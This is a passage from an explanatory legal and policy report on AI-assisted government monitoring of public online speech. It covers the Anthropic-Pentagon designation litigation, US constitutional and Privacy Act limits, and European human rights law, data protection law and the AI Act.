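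The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It agreed that Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She noted that the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers deliberate subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes.

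The two courts don't directly contradict each other on what the statutes mean. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law before her, and the majority didn't need to decide whether AI analysis of purchased data is lawful.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, the designation under the 2018 law was apparently still in force. The department had already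 planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Brandi Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

### Whether companies should set the limits

Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If Amodei can stop the military from doing something lawful, the head of another company could use the same power to block a policy that most voters want. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical technology shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses. OpenAI makes a milder version of the argument in its principles, which leave such questions to democratic institutions instead of "a small group of private actors".

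The objection is strong when a supplier can change or withdraw a model that soldiers already depend on, but much weaker when both sides agree on the limits in advance. The department was free to buy another company's model. Amodei acknowledged this and offered to help with the transition, and several other suppliers were available within months. Even OpenAI, which gained from Anthropic's exclusion, told the government that it shouldn't designate Anthropic a risk.

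When the law doesn't address a kind of monitoring, "any lawful use" also leaves the decision to the officials who want to do it, rather than to voters. Congress could settle the matter, but it has argued about purchased data for years. A contract can fill the gap while legislators debate, as when OpenAI and the department agreed to a restriction on such data within days.

Contracts are a poor substitute for legislation in other ways. The public has seen only extracts of OpenAI's agreement, which the two parties can change at any time. People whose posts the department reads probably couldn't sue over a breach, and might never learn of one. OpenAI could end the contract, but it would lose a large customer and perhaps face the same treatment as Anthropic. The wording can also be careless. A Lawfare writer who supports Anthropic's lawsuit still told the company that its red lines "need some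 refinement".

Contractual limits also depend on the government accepting them. Henderson warned that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat itself. OpenAI has a clause on purchased data because the department agreed to it. If a later secretary wants the clause removed, OpenAI will have to negotiate knowing that Anthropic was designated a threat.

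## Limits in United States law

US law forbids very little reading of public posts, so a contract that allows "any lawful use" of a model permits most of it. The main limits come from the Fourth Amendment, which restricts how the government obtains information; the First Amendment, which protects speech; and the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts what federal agencies keep on file. Each has large gaps, and people who sue to enforce these limits usually have to show that monitoring has harmed them.

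### Why reading public posts is not a search

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, and police generally need a judge's warrant to search someone's home, phone or private messages. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have asked whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. The Supreme Court held in *Katz* that people have no such expectation in what they "knowingly" expose to the public, so police can read a public post without a warrant. Posts restricted to friends get little more protection in practice, because courts have mostly held that users take the risk that a friend will show the posts to the police.

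In the 1970s, the Court also decided that people give up their expectation of privacy in information they hand to a bank or phone company. This third-party doctrine let the government obtain a great deal of personal data without a warrant.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception. Investigators had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had used. The Court ruled that they needed a warrant for even seven days of such records. Chief Justice John Roberts called the data "a detailed chronicle of a person's physical presence", as Just Security recounts. He reasoned that people don't really choose to share their location, since phones report it automatically and are hard to live without.

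In June 2026, *Chatrie v. United States* extended this reasoning to much shorter periods. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had made Google search its users' location histories for phones near the bank. The Court reasoned that even a brief history could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally. Police now have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment to make Google tell them who was near a demonstration.

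### Whether a profile could be a search

Carpenter and Chatrie concern people's movements, not their posts. But they strengthen the mosaic theory, which holds that collecting many public facts can be a search even if observing each one is not. In 2012, five justices showed sympathy for the theory in a case about police who tracked a car by GPS for 28 days. In 2021, a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to planes that photographed Baltimore all day. Anyone could have seen a person cross a street, but the stored images let police work out where people lived and whom they met.

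A model that profiles someone from ten years of comments does something similar. The comment about a hook turn was public, but its writer never said they lived in Melbourne. If the Fourth Amendment protects people from what the government can deduce by combining records, it shouldn't matter much whether those records are photographs or written comments.

There are good arguments on the other side. People choose to post, but they can hardly avoid moving around. Judges would also struggle to decide whether reading became a search after 50 posts, after 500, or only when a program did the reading. And when the Court ruled in 2001 that police needed a warrant to point a heat sensor at a house, it stressed that the public didn't generally use such devices, whereas more than a billion people use AI.

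No appeals court seems to have held that analysing public posts is a search. The argument that it is one would probably be stronger for a profile that combined posts with location data and purchases, because people don't knowingly publish their location data or purchases.

### How agencies buy data instead of getting a warrant

Under Carpenter v. United States, an agency would need a warrant to demand a week of someone's movements from a phone company. Agencies argue that the ruling applies only when the government compels a company to produce records, and that they can therefore buy similar records from brokers without a warrant. Much of the location data they buy comes from phone apps.

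A 1986 law has a similar gap. It generally forbids phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving customers' records to the government. But it lets them give private businesses records other than the contents of messages, and it doesn't cover most data brokers, who can then sell those records to the government.

The purchases can be very large. Just Security cites press reports that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. The database includes some people's browsing history and the contents of some communications, so this gap can expose private speech as well as movements.

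The agencies' position has some logic, because brokers sell to advertisers and hedge funds, and it would be odd if only the government couldn't buy. But the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people, and the Fourth Amendment has always restricted it more than private citizens. The seller's consent is also a weak basis for the practice, because the information describes somebody else. Carpenter held that a person keeps an interest in records that a company holds, and it would be strange if that interest disappeared once the company charged for them. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on whether the Fourth Amendment restricts these purchases.

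Until it does, the agencies mostly regulate themselves. A 2024 policy for the intelligence agencies promises extra protection for "sensitive" purchased data, but doesn't specify that location tracking counts as sensitive. Each agency decides whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifiable information, or more than a minimal amount that reveals their patterns of life. Each also chooses its safeguards, such as requiring written reasons for a search or deleting Americans' details.

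### When fear of surveillance is enough to sue

The First Amendment protects a critic more directly than the Fourth does. It generally forbids viewpoint discrimination, in which the government treats speech differently because of the opinion it expresses. It doesn't protect serious threats of violence, but since 2023 prosecutors have had to show that the speaker at least recklessly ignored the risk that the words would be taken as a threat. A citizen whom officials punished for posts insulting ICE would have a strong case, but it would be much weaker if officials had only read the posts.

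The main obstacle is standing. Before a court will hear a case, the person bringing it must show a concrete injury that resulted from the conduct they are challenging and that the court can remedy.

In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people the Army had watched argued that its surveillance discouraged them from speaking. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four. It held that a subjective "chill" was not enough to sue without "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm". The plaintiffs objected to the programme's existence and to what the Army might later do with its files, but they couldn't point to any action it had taken against them.

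*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) made such cases even harder to bring. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who often spoke to people abroad challenged Section 702, the surveillance law that covers foreigners' messages. Some had begun flying to meetings to avoid phones and email. The Court ruled, again by five to four, that they lacked standing because their injury wasn't "certainly impending". The injury would occur only if the government targeted their contacts, used Section 702 rather than another power, got the secret court's approval, intercepted messages and picked up the plaintiffs' own among them. The cost of the flights didn't count either, because people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a harm they only fear.

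Together, these rulings make secret programmes hard to challenge in court, because people who sue have to show that the government watched them or probably will, and the government usually has the only proof. Edward Snowden's disclosures, which began about three months after the Clapper decision, helped some plaintiffs show that they had been watched. In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled against the NSA's phone records programme. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had standing to sue because a leaked order showed that the NSA was collecting records from the ACLU's phone company.

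A would-be speaker has a better chance of being allowed to sue if the government has threatened to punish the speech. Courts often allow a suit before anyone is punished if the threat is credible, since people shouldn't have to risk prison to find out whether a law is valid. Officials who announce that they will search for certain opinions and cancel the speakers' visas may therefore be easier to sue than officials who search in secret.

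### AAUP v. Rubio

Two academic associations sued over the arrest and deportation of pro-Palestinian students and scholars, and theirs was the first of the recent cases to reach a full trial. Rutgers AAUP-AFT's *Federal Judge Rules That Trump Administration Violated First Amendment* describes a nine-day trial with 15 witnesses. In September 2025, Judge William Young ruled for the associations in a case he called "perhaps the most important ever" to come before his court.

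Young held that noncitizens lawfully in the United States have the same free speech rights as citizens. In his account, officials chose a few people and punished them publicly to chill other people's speech. He didn't find that they had tried to deport everyone who held pro-Palestinian views. The plaintiffs could point to arrests such as Rümeysa Öztürk's, so they didn't have to rely on fear of an unknown programme.

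In January 2026, Young granted a remedy narrower than the finding, limiting it to certain members of the two associations. If the government changes the immigration status of one of them, the court will presume retaliation unless the government can show a legitimate reason. Because it is a trial court's decision, the ruling doesn't bind judges elsewhere.

### Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio

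A coalition of researchers brought a similar case over a visa policy that Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in May 2025 against what he called foreign censorship. Under the policy, consular officers were to examine applicants' CVs and public profiles for work in content moderation, fact-checking and misinformation research, according to the immigration law firm ILBSG.

On 14 July 2026, Chief Judge James Boasberg blocked the policy for now. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026), a statement by lawyers for the coalition, quotes his conclusion that it restricts protected research and advocacy "on the basis of viewpoint". Under the policy, people could lose their visas for favouring more moderation but not for favouring less. The government could have more easily defended a neutral rule, such as one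 asking every applicant about previous employers.

Boasberg's preliminary order suspends the policy while the case continues. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports that he found the coalition "likely" to prove its case. ILBSG pointed out that the government could appeal.

### UAW v. State Department

The three unions' case about social media surveillance is the closest to mass monitoring. The UAW, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers say they want a permanent injunction against the alleged programme and want to stop the government from using the posts it has already collected.

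In EFF's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the unions' lawyers argue that the government causes harm by singling out certain viewpoints, threatening people who hold them and making applicants disclose their accounts. They also argue that it keeps other union members from hearing what their noncitizen colleagues would have said. This last argument matters for citizens, who may hear less debate even though they have no visa to lose.

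The U.S. Department of State (2026) and the other defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case. They argued that a broad order would interfere with the administration of immigration law, contrary to three provisions, and that the unions lacked standing. They based the standing argument partly on Laird.

On 1 October 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused, and found that the unions had both associational and organisational standing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. Associational standing lets a group sue for members who could have sued on their own. Organisational standing rests on harm to the group itself, such as members resigning from leadership roles because they fear being seen with the union.

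EFF's *A Victory for Freedom of Speech Online* (2026) quotes the core of Hellerstein's reasoning. He wrote that it was "objectively reasonable" for noncitizens to limit what they say, given "the credible threat of adverse immigration action". He added that the threat would deter "a person of ordinary firmness", a standard courts use to decide whether the government has retaliated against speech.

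This reasoning explains how the unions could succeed where the plaintiffs in Laird failed. In 1972, the Supreme Court noted that the Army had not regulated the people it watched, forbidden them anything or compelled them to act. By contrast, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security can cancel a visa, detain its holder and refuse a work permit, and officials have publicly promised to use such powers against people with certain views. A citizen who fears that ICE has put her name in a file would find it harder to distinguish her case from Laird.

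The unions had also told the judge about *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, a Supreme Court decision of 29 April 2026, and argued that it supported their standing, as Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* reports. In that case, a pregnancy centre opposed to abortion wanted a federal court to hear its challenge to a New Jersey subpoena for information about its donors. The cases are similar in that people may avoid a group if the government can find out that they belong to it. But the centre had itself received a subpoena, while the unions are challenging a programme that the government hasn't fully described.

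Hellerstein's ruling leaves open whether the government broke the law. A judge considering a motion to dismiss generally asks whether the plaintiffs could win if their allegations were true. The unions still have to prove that the programme exists as they describe it, that it selects people by viewpoint and that it caused their members' silence. The court has granted no relief, so the alleged surveillance can continue. Hellerstein ordered the government to answer the complaint by 16 October and called both sides to a conference five days later.

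If the case goes ahead, the unions can ask for documents and question officials under oath. The documents and testimony could provide the first reliable evidence of whether the "artificial intelligence" described in their complaint includes a language model.

### How far these rulings reach

In a similar case, the *Stanford Daily*, a student newspaper, and two anonymous students with visas sued Rubio and the Secretary of Homeland Security. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the case (*Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*).

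People outside the country are in a weaker position. Two organisations that promote documentary films challenged the rule that visa applicants must list their social media accounts. Judge Timothy Kelly dismissed their case in a *Memorandum Opinion* (2023), writing that their claims ran "headlong into the discretion entrusted to Congress and to the President" over immigration.

The documentary case differs from the union case in two ways, either of which could explain the result. The film groups challenged a rule that applied to nearly every applicant, whatever their opinions, and they sued before officials began announcing which opinions they disliked. If the second difference matters more, a future administration could keep the same software and avoid many lawsuits by saying less about it. None of these rulings comes from the Supreme Court, which has often deferred to the government on immigration.

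### What the Privacy Act forbids agencies to keep

Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, after Watergate and the revelations about the Army's files. Unlike the constitutional rules, the Act specifically bars federal agencies from keeping any "record describing how any individual exercises rights guaranteed by the First Amendment". The Act defines keeping a record to include collecting, using and sharing it, so an agency can't avoid the ban by deleting a file after a week.

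The clause makes exceptions for records that a statute or the person concerned expressly authorises, and for records "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity". The last exception matters most for ICE and the FBI, because nearly everything they do can be described as law enforcement.

Courts disagree about whether the exception requires an agency to have a law enforcement reason for keeping a record as well as for collecting it. A federal appeals court in California held in 2019 that it does, and ordered the FBI to erase a 2004 memo about the website Antiwar.com. The FBI had concluded that the site posed no threat but kept the memo. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., had decided in 1996 that an agency could keep a record if it had a good reason to collect it. Under that rule, a model's false alarm could stay on file for years after an analyst had cleared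 the person.

The Act also covers only US citizens and permanent residents, so it doesn't protect foreign students and workers on visas, who have the most to fear from a file about their opinions. It doesn't apply to local police or private companies either, though a contractor that runs a file system for a federal agency has to follow it.

People who sue under the Act may gain little. They can win damages only if the agency broke the law intentionally or wilfully. The Supreme Court limited those damages to financial losses in 2012, and someone who stopped posting out of fear has usually lost no money.

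### Bills in Congress

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, the best-known attempt to close the data-purchase gap, would stop federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed it in 2024 by 219 votes to 199, with support from both parties, but the Senate didn't take it up. A similar bipartisan bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in July 2026, according to Just Security.

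Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. The dispute over Section 702 gives them some leverage, because the intelligence agencies want Congress to restore that law.

A ban on purchases would make it harder to identify anonymous writers and see who attends protests, but it would do much less to protect public posts. The version that the House passed exempted information that people had voluntarily made public, if the seller had obtained it lawfully and in line with the platform's terms. A company that scraped a platform against its rules might therefore have been unable to sell the posts to an agency, but an official partner of the platform could have.

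Congress has apparently passed no law on the use of AI to read public speech. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants one. Such a law would need to cover analysis as well as collection, because a rule about how an agency may obtain posts would not limit what it does with posts it already has.

### An agency that monitors posts about itself

Suppose 20,000 public posts a day mention a federal law enforcement agency. A language model labels 12,000 of them as critical and another ten as threats, and the agency stores each label with the author's name.

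| Step | Rules that apply | Where no rule applies, or only a weak one |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the posts | The platform's terms of use | The Fourth Amendment doesn't cover public posts, and authors usually can't enforce the platform's terms |
| Labelling them | The First Amendment, if the agency singles out a viewpoint | Authors may lack standing, and no federal statute sets a maximum error rate |
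| Storing authors' names | The Privacy Act | Visa holders have no protection, and law enforcement records are exempt |
| Identifying pseudonymous authors | If the agency subpoenas the platform, the platform or the author can object in court | The agency can search public pages or buy data without asking a court |
| Acting against an author | The First Amendment forbids retaliation for protected speech | Courts rarely review a visa refusal abroad |

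The agency has the best case for storing the ten names attached to threats, since investigating threats against its staff is an authorised law enforcement activity. It would have more trouble justifying the other 12,000. It could argue that angry critics sometimes become dangerous and that it needs their earlier posts to notice the change. A court might accept that for someone whose posts were becoming more violent, but the same argument would justify keeping a file on anyone who has ever complained.

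Storing the posts without their authors' names might not make them anonymous, because searching the web for an unusual sentence can often lead to the account that posted it. The Privacy Act defines a record partly by whether it contains a name or another identifier, and it is unclear whether the exact text of a public post would count as an identifier.

The Act also requires an agency to announce publicly any system of records it keeps, defined as a group of files from which the agency retrieves information by name or another personal identifier. To decide whether files meet this definition, courts have looked at how staff actually search them. An officer who asks a language model which people have complained about the director hasn't searched by name or identifier, so the agency could argue that it has no such system to announce. The ban on recording protected speech applies more widely,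 but people can hardly invoke it if they don't know the file exists.

A citizen who suspects she is among the 12,000 can ask to see her file, but the Act lets law enforcement agencies exempt many of their systems from such requests. If the agency refuses and no agent ever contacts her, she may have a valid claim but no evidence to bring it.

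## Limits in European law

A European who suspects that the police keep a file on her posts has stronger rights than an American would. European law protects personal information even when it is public, and she may be able to challenge secret monitoring without proving that she was monitored.

In Europe, the rights of people whose online speech is monitored come from two separate legal systems. The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including the United Kingdom, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints under it. The European Union, which has 27 members, adds detailed rules on personal data and AI. The United Kingdom kept most of the EU's data protection rules after leaving.

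### When a government may interfere

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence, and Article 10 protects freedom of expression. A government that interferes with either right must have a basis in law that is clear enough for people to foresee how officials may use their powers. The interference must pursue a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime. It must also be "necessary in a democratic society", meaning that it meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to the aim.

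A police force that collects public posts to find plans to burn down a hotel housing asylum seekers has a legitimate aim. It could still break the European Convention on Human Rights if no published rule limited what officers may search for, or if it kept the posts of everyone who had complained about the hotel.

The European Court of Human Rights considers what the authorities do with a person's posts as well as whether the person could expect privacy in them, which is the main question in American courts. In *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), it held that public information can fall within private life when the authorities systematically collect and store it. In *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), British police had used a database on "domestic extremism" to record which demonstrations John Catt, an elderly peace campaigner, had attended. The court ruled that keeping the records violated Article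 8, partly because they revealed his political opinions. A government that stored the names of its online critics would have trouble distinguishing its records from those the police kept on Catt.

### Big Brother Watch and the safeguards for bulk interception

After Edward Snowden's disclosures, campaign groups and journalists challenged Britain's bulk interception of private communications. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) that the system had three fundamental flaws. No independent body authorised the interception. Applications for warrants didn't list the categories of selectors, the search terms used to pick out messages. Staff could use a selector linked to a particular person, such as an email address, without first getting internal approval. The court also found too little protection for journalists' confidential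 material.

The European Court of Human Rights has not forbidden bulk interception. As the barrister Julian Milford (2021) explained, governments have wide discretion to choose such a system but less over its safeguards, which the court assesses against eight criteria. These cover the grounds for interception, the approval process, the handling, sharing and deletion of material, and independent supervision and review. The court called for "end-to-end safeguards" because the intrusion grows as an agency moves from collecting messages to selecting and examining them.

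If the same safeguards applied to a language model, an independent body would approve the programme in advance and see the kinds of instruction officers planned to use, such as "find threats against public buildings". An instruction about a named person would need its own approval. The agency would also need rules on how long it kept the labels and who else could see them.

European law could have the same gap as the American rules on Section 702 searches. A question about who is organising a march contains no names, so it might not count as a selector linked to a person. To close the gap, approval would have to cover the model's answers as well as the instructions it is given.

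A model also examines messages while it selects them. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) criticised the judgment because accessing data no longer counts as "a separate and further interference" with privacy. A government could therefore argue that a model reading millions of messages is just an early, mild stage, and that the serious intrusion starts when an analyst opens one. That argument is weak if the model has already recorded each writer's opinions, but the court hasn't ruled on it. It also hasn't extended these safeguards to public posts, and a government would surely argue that weaker ones are enough for those.

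### Glukhin and the protester on Telegram

In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist holding a protest banner. According to a police report, an anti-extremism unit found a photograph of him through "monitoring of the internet". Officers saved screenshots from a public Telegram channel, worked out who he was and found his address. A week after the protest, they arrested him at an underground station. He said they told him that facial recognition cameras had identified him. A court fined him about €283 for not giving notice of a demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object".

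In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. It found no pressing social need to use technology as intrusive as facial recognition against a peaceful protester, and warned that doing so could discourage others from protesting. *Human rights limitations to face recognition technology* (Dzehtsiarou, 2024) lists the collection and storage of Telegram screenshots as an interference alongside the facial recognition. Russian law also did not limit when or why police could use the technology.

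Language models could make it cheaper for police to go from a post to a name to an arrest, much as they did in this case. An agent that identifies a writer from hobbies and old jobs can have the same effect as a camera that recognises a face. But much of the court's reasoning depends on the special sensitivity of biometric data, which are measurements of the body and don't include a writer's hobbies. The judgment also doesn't stop police from looking at public channels for evidence of serious crime. It probably did little for protesters in Moscow, since Russia had left the Convention in September 2022.

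### Public posts as personal data

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies and most public bodies. The Law Enforcement Directive covers the police when they deal with crime or threats to public security. Both define personal data as information about an identified or identifiable person, with no exception for information that is public.

A pseudonymous account can count as personal data under European law if its owner is identifiable. That depends partly on how much time and money it would take to identify them, so cheaper deanonymisation should bring more accounts under the law's protection.

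Under the directive, police must have a specific purpose for collecting posts and must keep no more than they need. They also have to distinguish, as far as possible, suspects from other people and facts from personal assessments. They shouldn't record a label such as "hostile to the police" as a fact. Automated systems must log who consulted the data and when, and make it possible to establish why.

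Political opinions get extra protection. Police may process them only when strictly necessary, and only if a law authorises it, someone's vital interests are at stake, or the person has "manifestly" made the information public. A post that attacks a minister seems to meet the last condition, which weakens the protection for the speech most likely to interest a government. The police would still have to show why they needed to record it.

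The exception for public information is narrower when a model infers an opinion from posts about music or sport. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive trait also qualify for special protection. In 2024, it held that a man who had mentioned his homosexuality at a public event hadn't thereby allowed Meta to process other data about his sexuality. Both cases arose under the GDPR, but similar reasoning would make it hard for police to claim that someone who posted about Taylor Swift had made her party allegiance public.

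The directive also forbids basing a decision that seriously harms someone solely on automated processing, unless a law allows it and provides safeguards such as human intervention. An agency could try to satisfy this rule by having an officer sign whatever the model recommends.

### Fines for scraping

Regulators have repeatedly rejected the idea that anyone may collect public data for any purpose. Their best-known target is Clearview AI, an American company that scraped billions of photographs to build a facial recognition service. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that European law applies to it, so the regulators have struggled to enforce these decisions. Britain's regulator fined it £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator lacked jurisdiction,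 but a higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that it had it.

Organisations based in Europe are easier to penalise. In 2021, Sweden's regulator fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview unlawfully. France fined the company KASPR €240,000 in 2024 for collecting contact details from LinkedIn, including those of users who had restricted who could see them. Ireland imposed the largest penalty in 2022, when it fined Meta €265 million for failing to prevent scraping. Facebook features had let outsiders collect details of some 533 million users.

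These decisions suggest that a contractor in Europe would need a better defence than the fact that the posts were public, though none of them involved a government collecting political posts.

### What the AI Act bans and what it only regulates

The EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, regulates AI by use. Its bans have applied since February 2025, and two could cover speech monitoring. One forbids using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether somebody will commit a crime. An EU police force could breach this ban if it made a request like ICE's, for psychological profiles and signs of "empathy or affiliation" with violent groups, and let a model decide from the profile alone. The other forbids scoring people on their social behaviour or traits over time if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated setting.

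The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and school, and it bans using AI to infer people's political opinions from biometric data such as images of their faces. Neither ban covers written posts, and the Act doesn't forbid a police force to use AI to guess people's politics from what they write.

Other uses are "high-risk", which means they are legal but come with duties, such as testing for accuracy, keeping records and having trained people oversee the system.

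| Use of a model | Likely status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Police count posts about a march by topic | Not high-risk |
| Police profile people while investigating a crime | High-risk |
| Police predict a person's future crimes from a profile alone | Banned |
| Officials use an applicant's posts to help decide on a visa | High-risk |
| An intelligence service does any of these solely for national security | Outside the Act |

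The same software can move from one row of the table to the next as soon as officers group its labels by author. Outsiders may not notice, because the Act puts police and migration systems in a non-public part of the EU's register.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier delayed them, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as law enforcement and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts. The law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says they were delayed because the technical standards and official guidelines weren't ready. That may be true, but the delay gives police another 16 months in which the Act doesn't require them to test a profiling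 system for accuracy. The amendment's new bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, concern sexual images and don't affect speech monitoring.

The EU AI Act's exclusion for national security has no end date. It covers systems used exclusively for that purpose, even if a private contractor runs them, and EU data protection law has a similar exclusion. A government that treats a protest movement as a security threat could therefore avoid both laws by assigning the monitoring to its intelligence service. The European Convention on Human Rights would still apply, as it did to Britain's interception programme.

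### Britain's internet intelligence unit

In July 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport, England, and riots followed in many towns. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, later warned in *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder* that forces must prioritise intelligence on disorder. A year after the murders, the government announced a National Internet Intelligence Investigations team. The policing minister, Diana Johnson, told a parliamentary committee that the team would "monitor social media intelligence" and help local forces manage threats to public safety.

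Newspapers said the team would target "anti-migrant" posts, but *Telegraph Whips Up Panic Over Police Using Social Media Intelligence* (Barth's Notes, 2025) pointed out that Johnson's letter never mentions anti-migrant sentiment. Critics still had reason to worry about how broadly the remit could be applied. In Big Brother Watch's *Police unit to monitor social media posts* (2025), Rebecca Vincent, then the civil liberties group's interim director, said it was unclear how police would use what they gathered. The Independent's *Elite police unit to monitor social media for anti-migrant posts* quoted Chris Philp, the opposition's home affairs spokesman, as saying that ministers wanted to control "what you post, what you share, what you think".

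By August 2026, the team had flagged 106 posts to local forces and made 50 referrals in June, when a murder case led to protests in Southampton. These figures come from freedom of information requests reported in the Free Speech Union's *Elite police squad reports over 100 social media posts to local forces* (2026). The union, which campaigns for people prosecuted over posts, doesn't say what the 106 posts contained. If most were threats or plans for arson, the team has been fairly restrained. The figures also don't show how many posts the team read or stored. The police coordination centre that hosts it now describes its work as understanding "protest-related activity", which covers much lawful speech.

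The team has apparently not disclosed its software, and there is no public evidence that it uses a language model. Some British police monitoring is still manual. In a diary published by the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police, a researcher describes scanning social media by hand after a tip about a protest, then reporting that the group's protests had always been peaceful and brief.

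The government's *Covert surveillance and property interference code of practice* (2024) sets out the main rules on when such work needs authorisation. Officers who search public posts for the name of an event don't normally need it, nor do researchers who use automated tools to look for common criminal terms. Officers should consider getting authorisation when they start systematically recording information about a particular person or group, even if the posts are public. Surrey Police and Sussex Police's *Internet Intelligence and Investigation Policy* (2024) applies this strictly. It treats persistent monitoring of an open profile without the owner's knowledge as directed surveillance, which requires authorisation.

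This is a real limit that American police don't generally face, but it has two weaknesses. First, a senior police officer can grant the authorisation, so no judge or other outsider has to agree beforehand. Second, the code exempts general searches because their focus on individuals is likely to be "sufficiently cursory". That was a fair assumption about keyword tools, but a model that reads every post about a march can note each author's views in the same pass, without an officer typing a name. The code tells officers to reconsider once research starts to focus on individuals, but with a model there may be no obvious moment when that happens.

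### Rights that take years to enforce

European law requires a government to justify collecting public posts. In the United States, people who object to the collection usually have to show how it harmed them. The European Court of Human Rights has let people challenge secret surveillance laws without proof that anyone watched them, if the law could apply to them and their own courts offer no effective remedy. The lawyers and journalists who lost *Clapper* at the US Supreme Court for lack of standing might have got a hearing at the European court. Data protection regulators in Europe can also investigate without a lawsuit from a victim.

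But a hearing can come too late to change much. *Big Brother Watch* took almost eight years, and Britain had already passed a new surveillance law by the time of the judgment (Voorhoof, *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, 2021). The legal basis for newer monitoring can be hard to find. In October 2025, a member of parliament asked for the statutory basis of another British unit, the National Security Online Information Team. The minister's answer described the team's work but named no statute (Parallel Parliament, *National Security Online Information Team*, 2025).

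The rules may do little to restrain an office that nobody is checking, as in the case of Prevent, the British government's counter-extremism scheme. Smith (2026) reports in *Government monitoring X for people who publicly criticise Prevent* that a unit linked to the Home Office logged 77 "observations" about critics of the scheme, both people and organisations, between March 2024 and February 2025. Most came from X, and some were newspaper articles. The unit filed them as "open-source complaints", which might have been an innocent way to track problems with the scheme if it had left out the names. Smith works for Rights & Security International, the charity that obtained the documents. The Home Office released them only after the charity successfully appealed to the Information Commissioner, and the charity still doesn't know whether software found the posts or who else has seen them.
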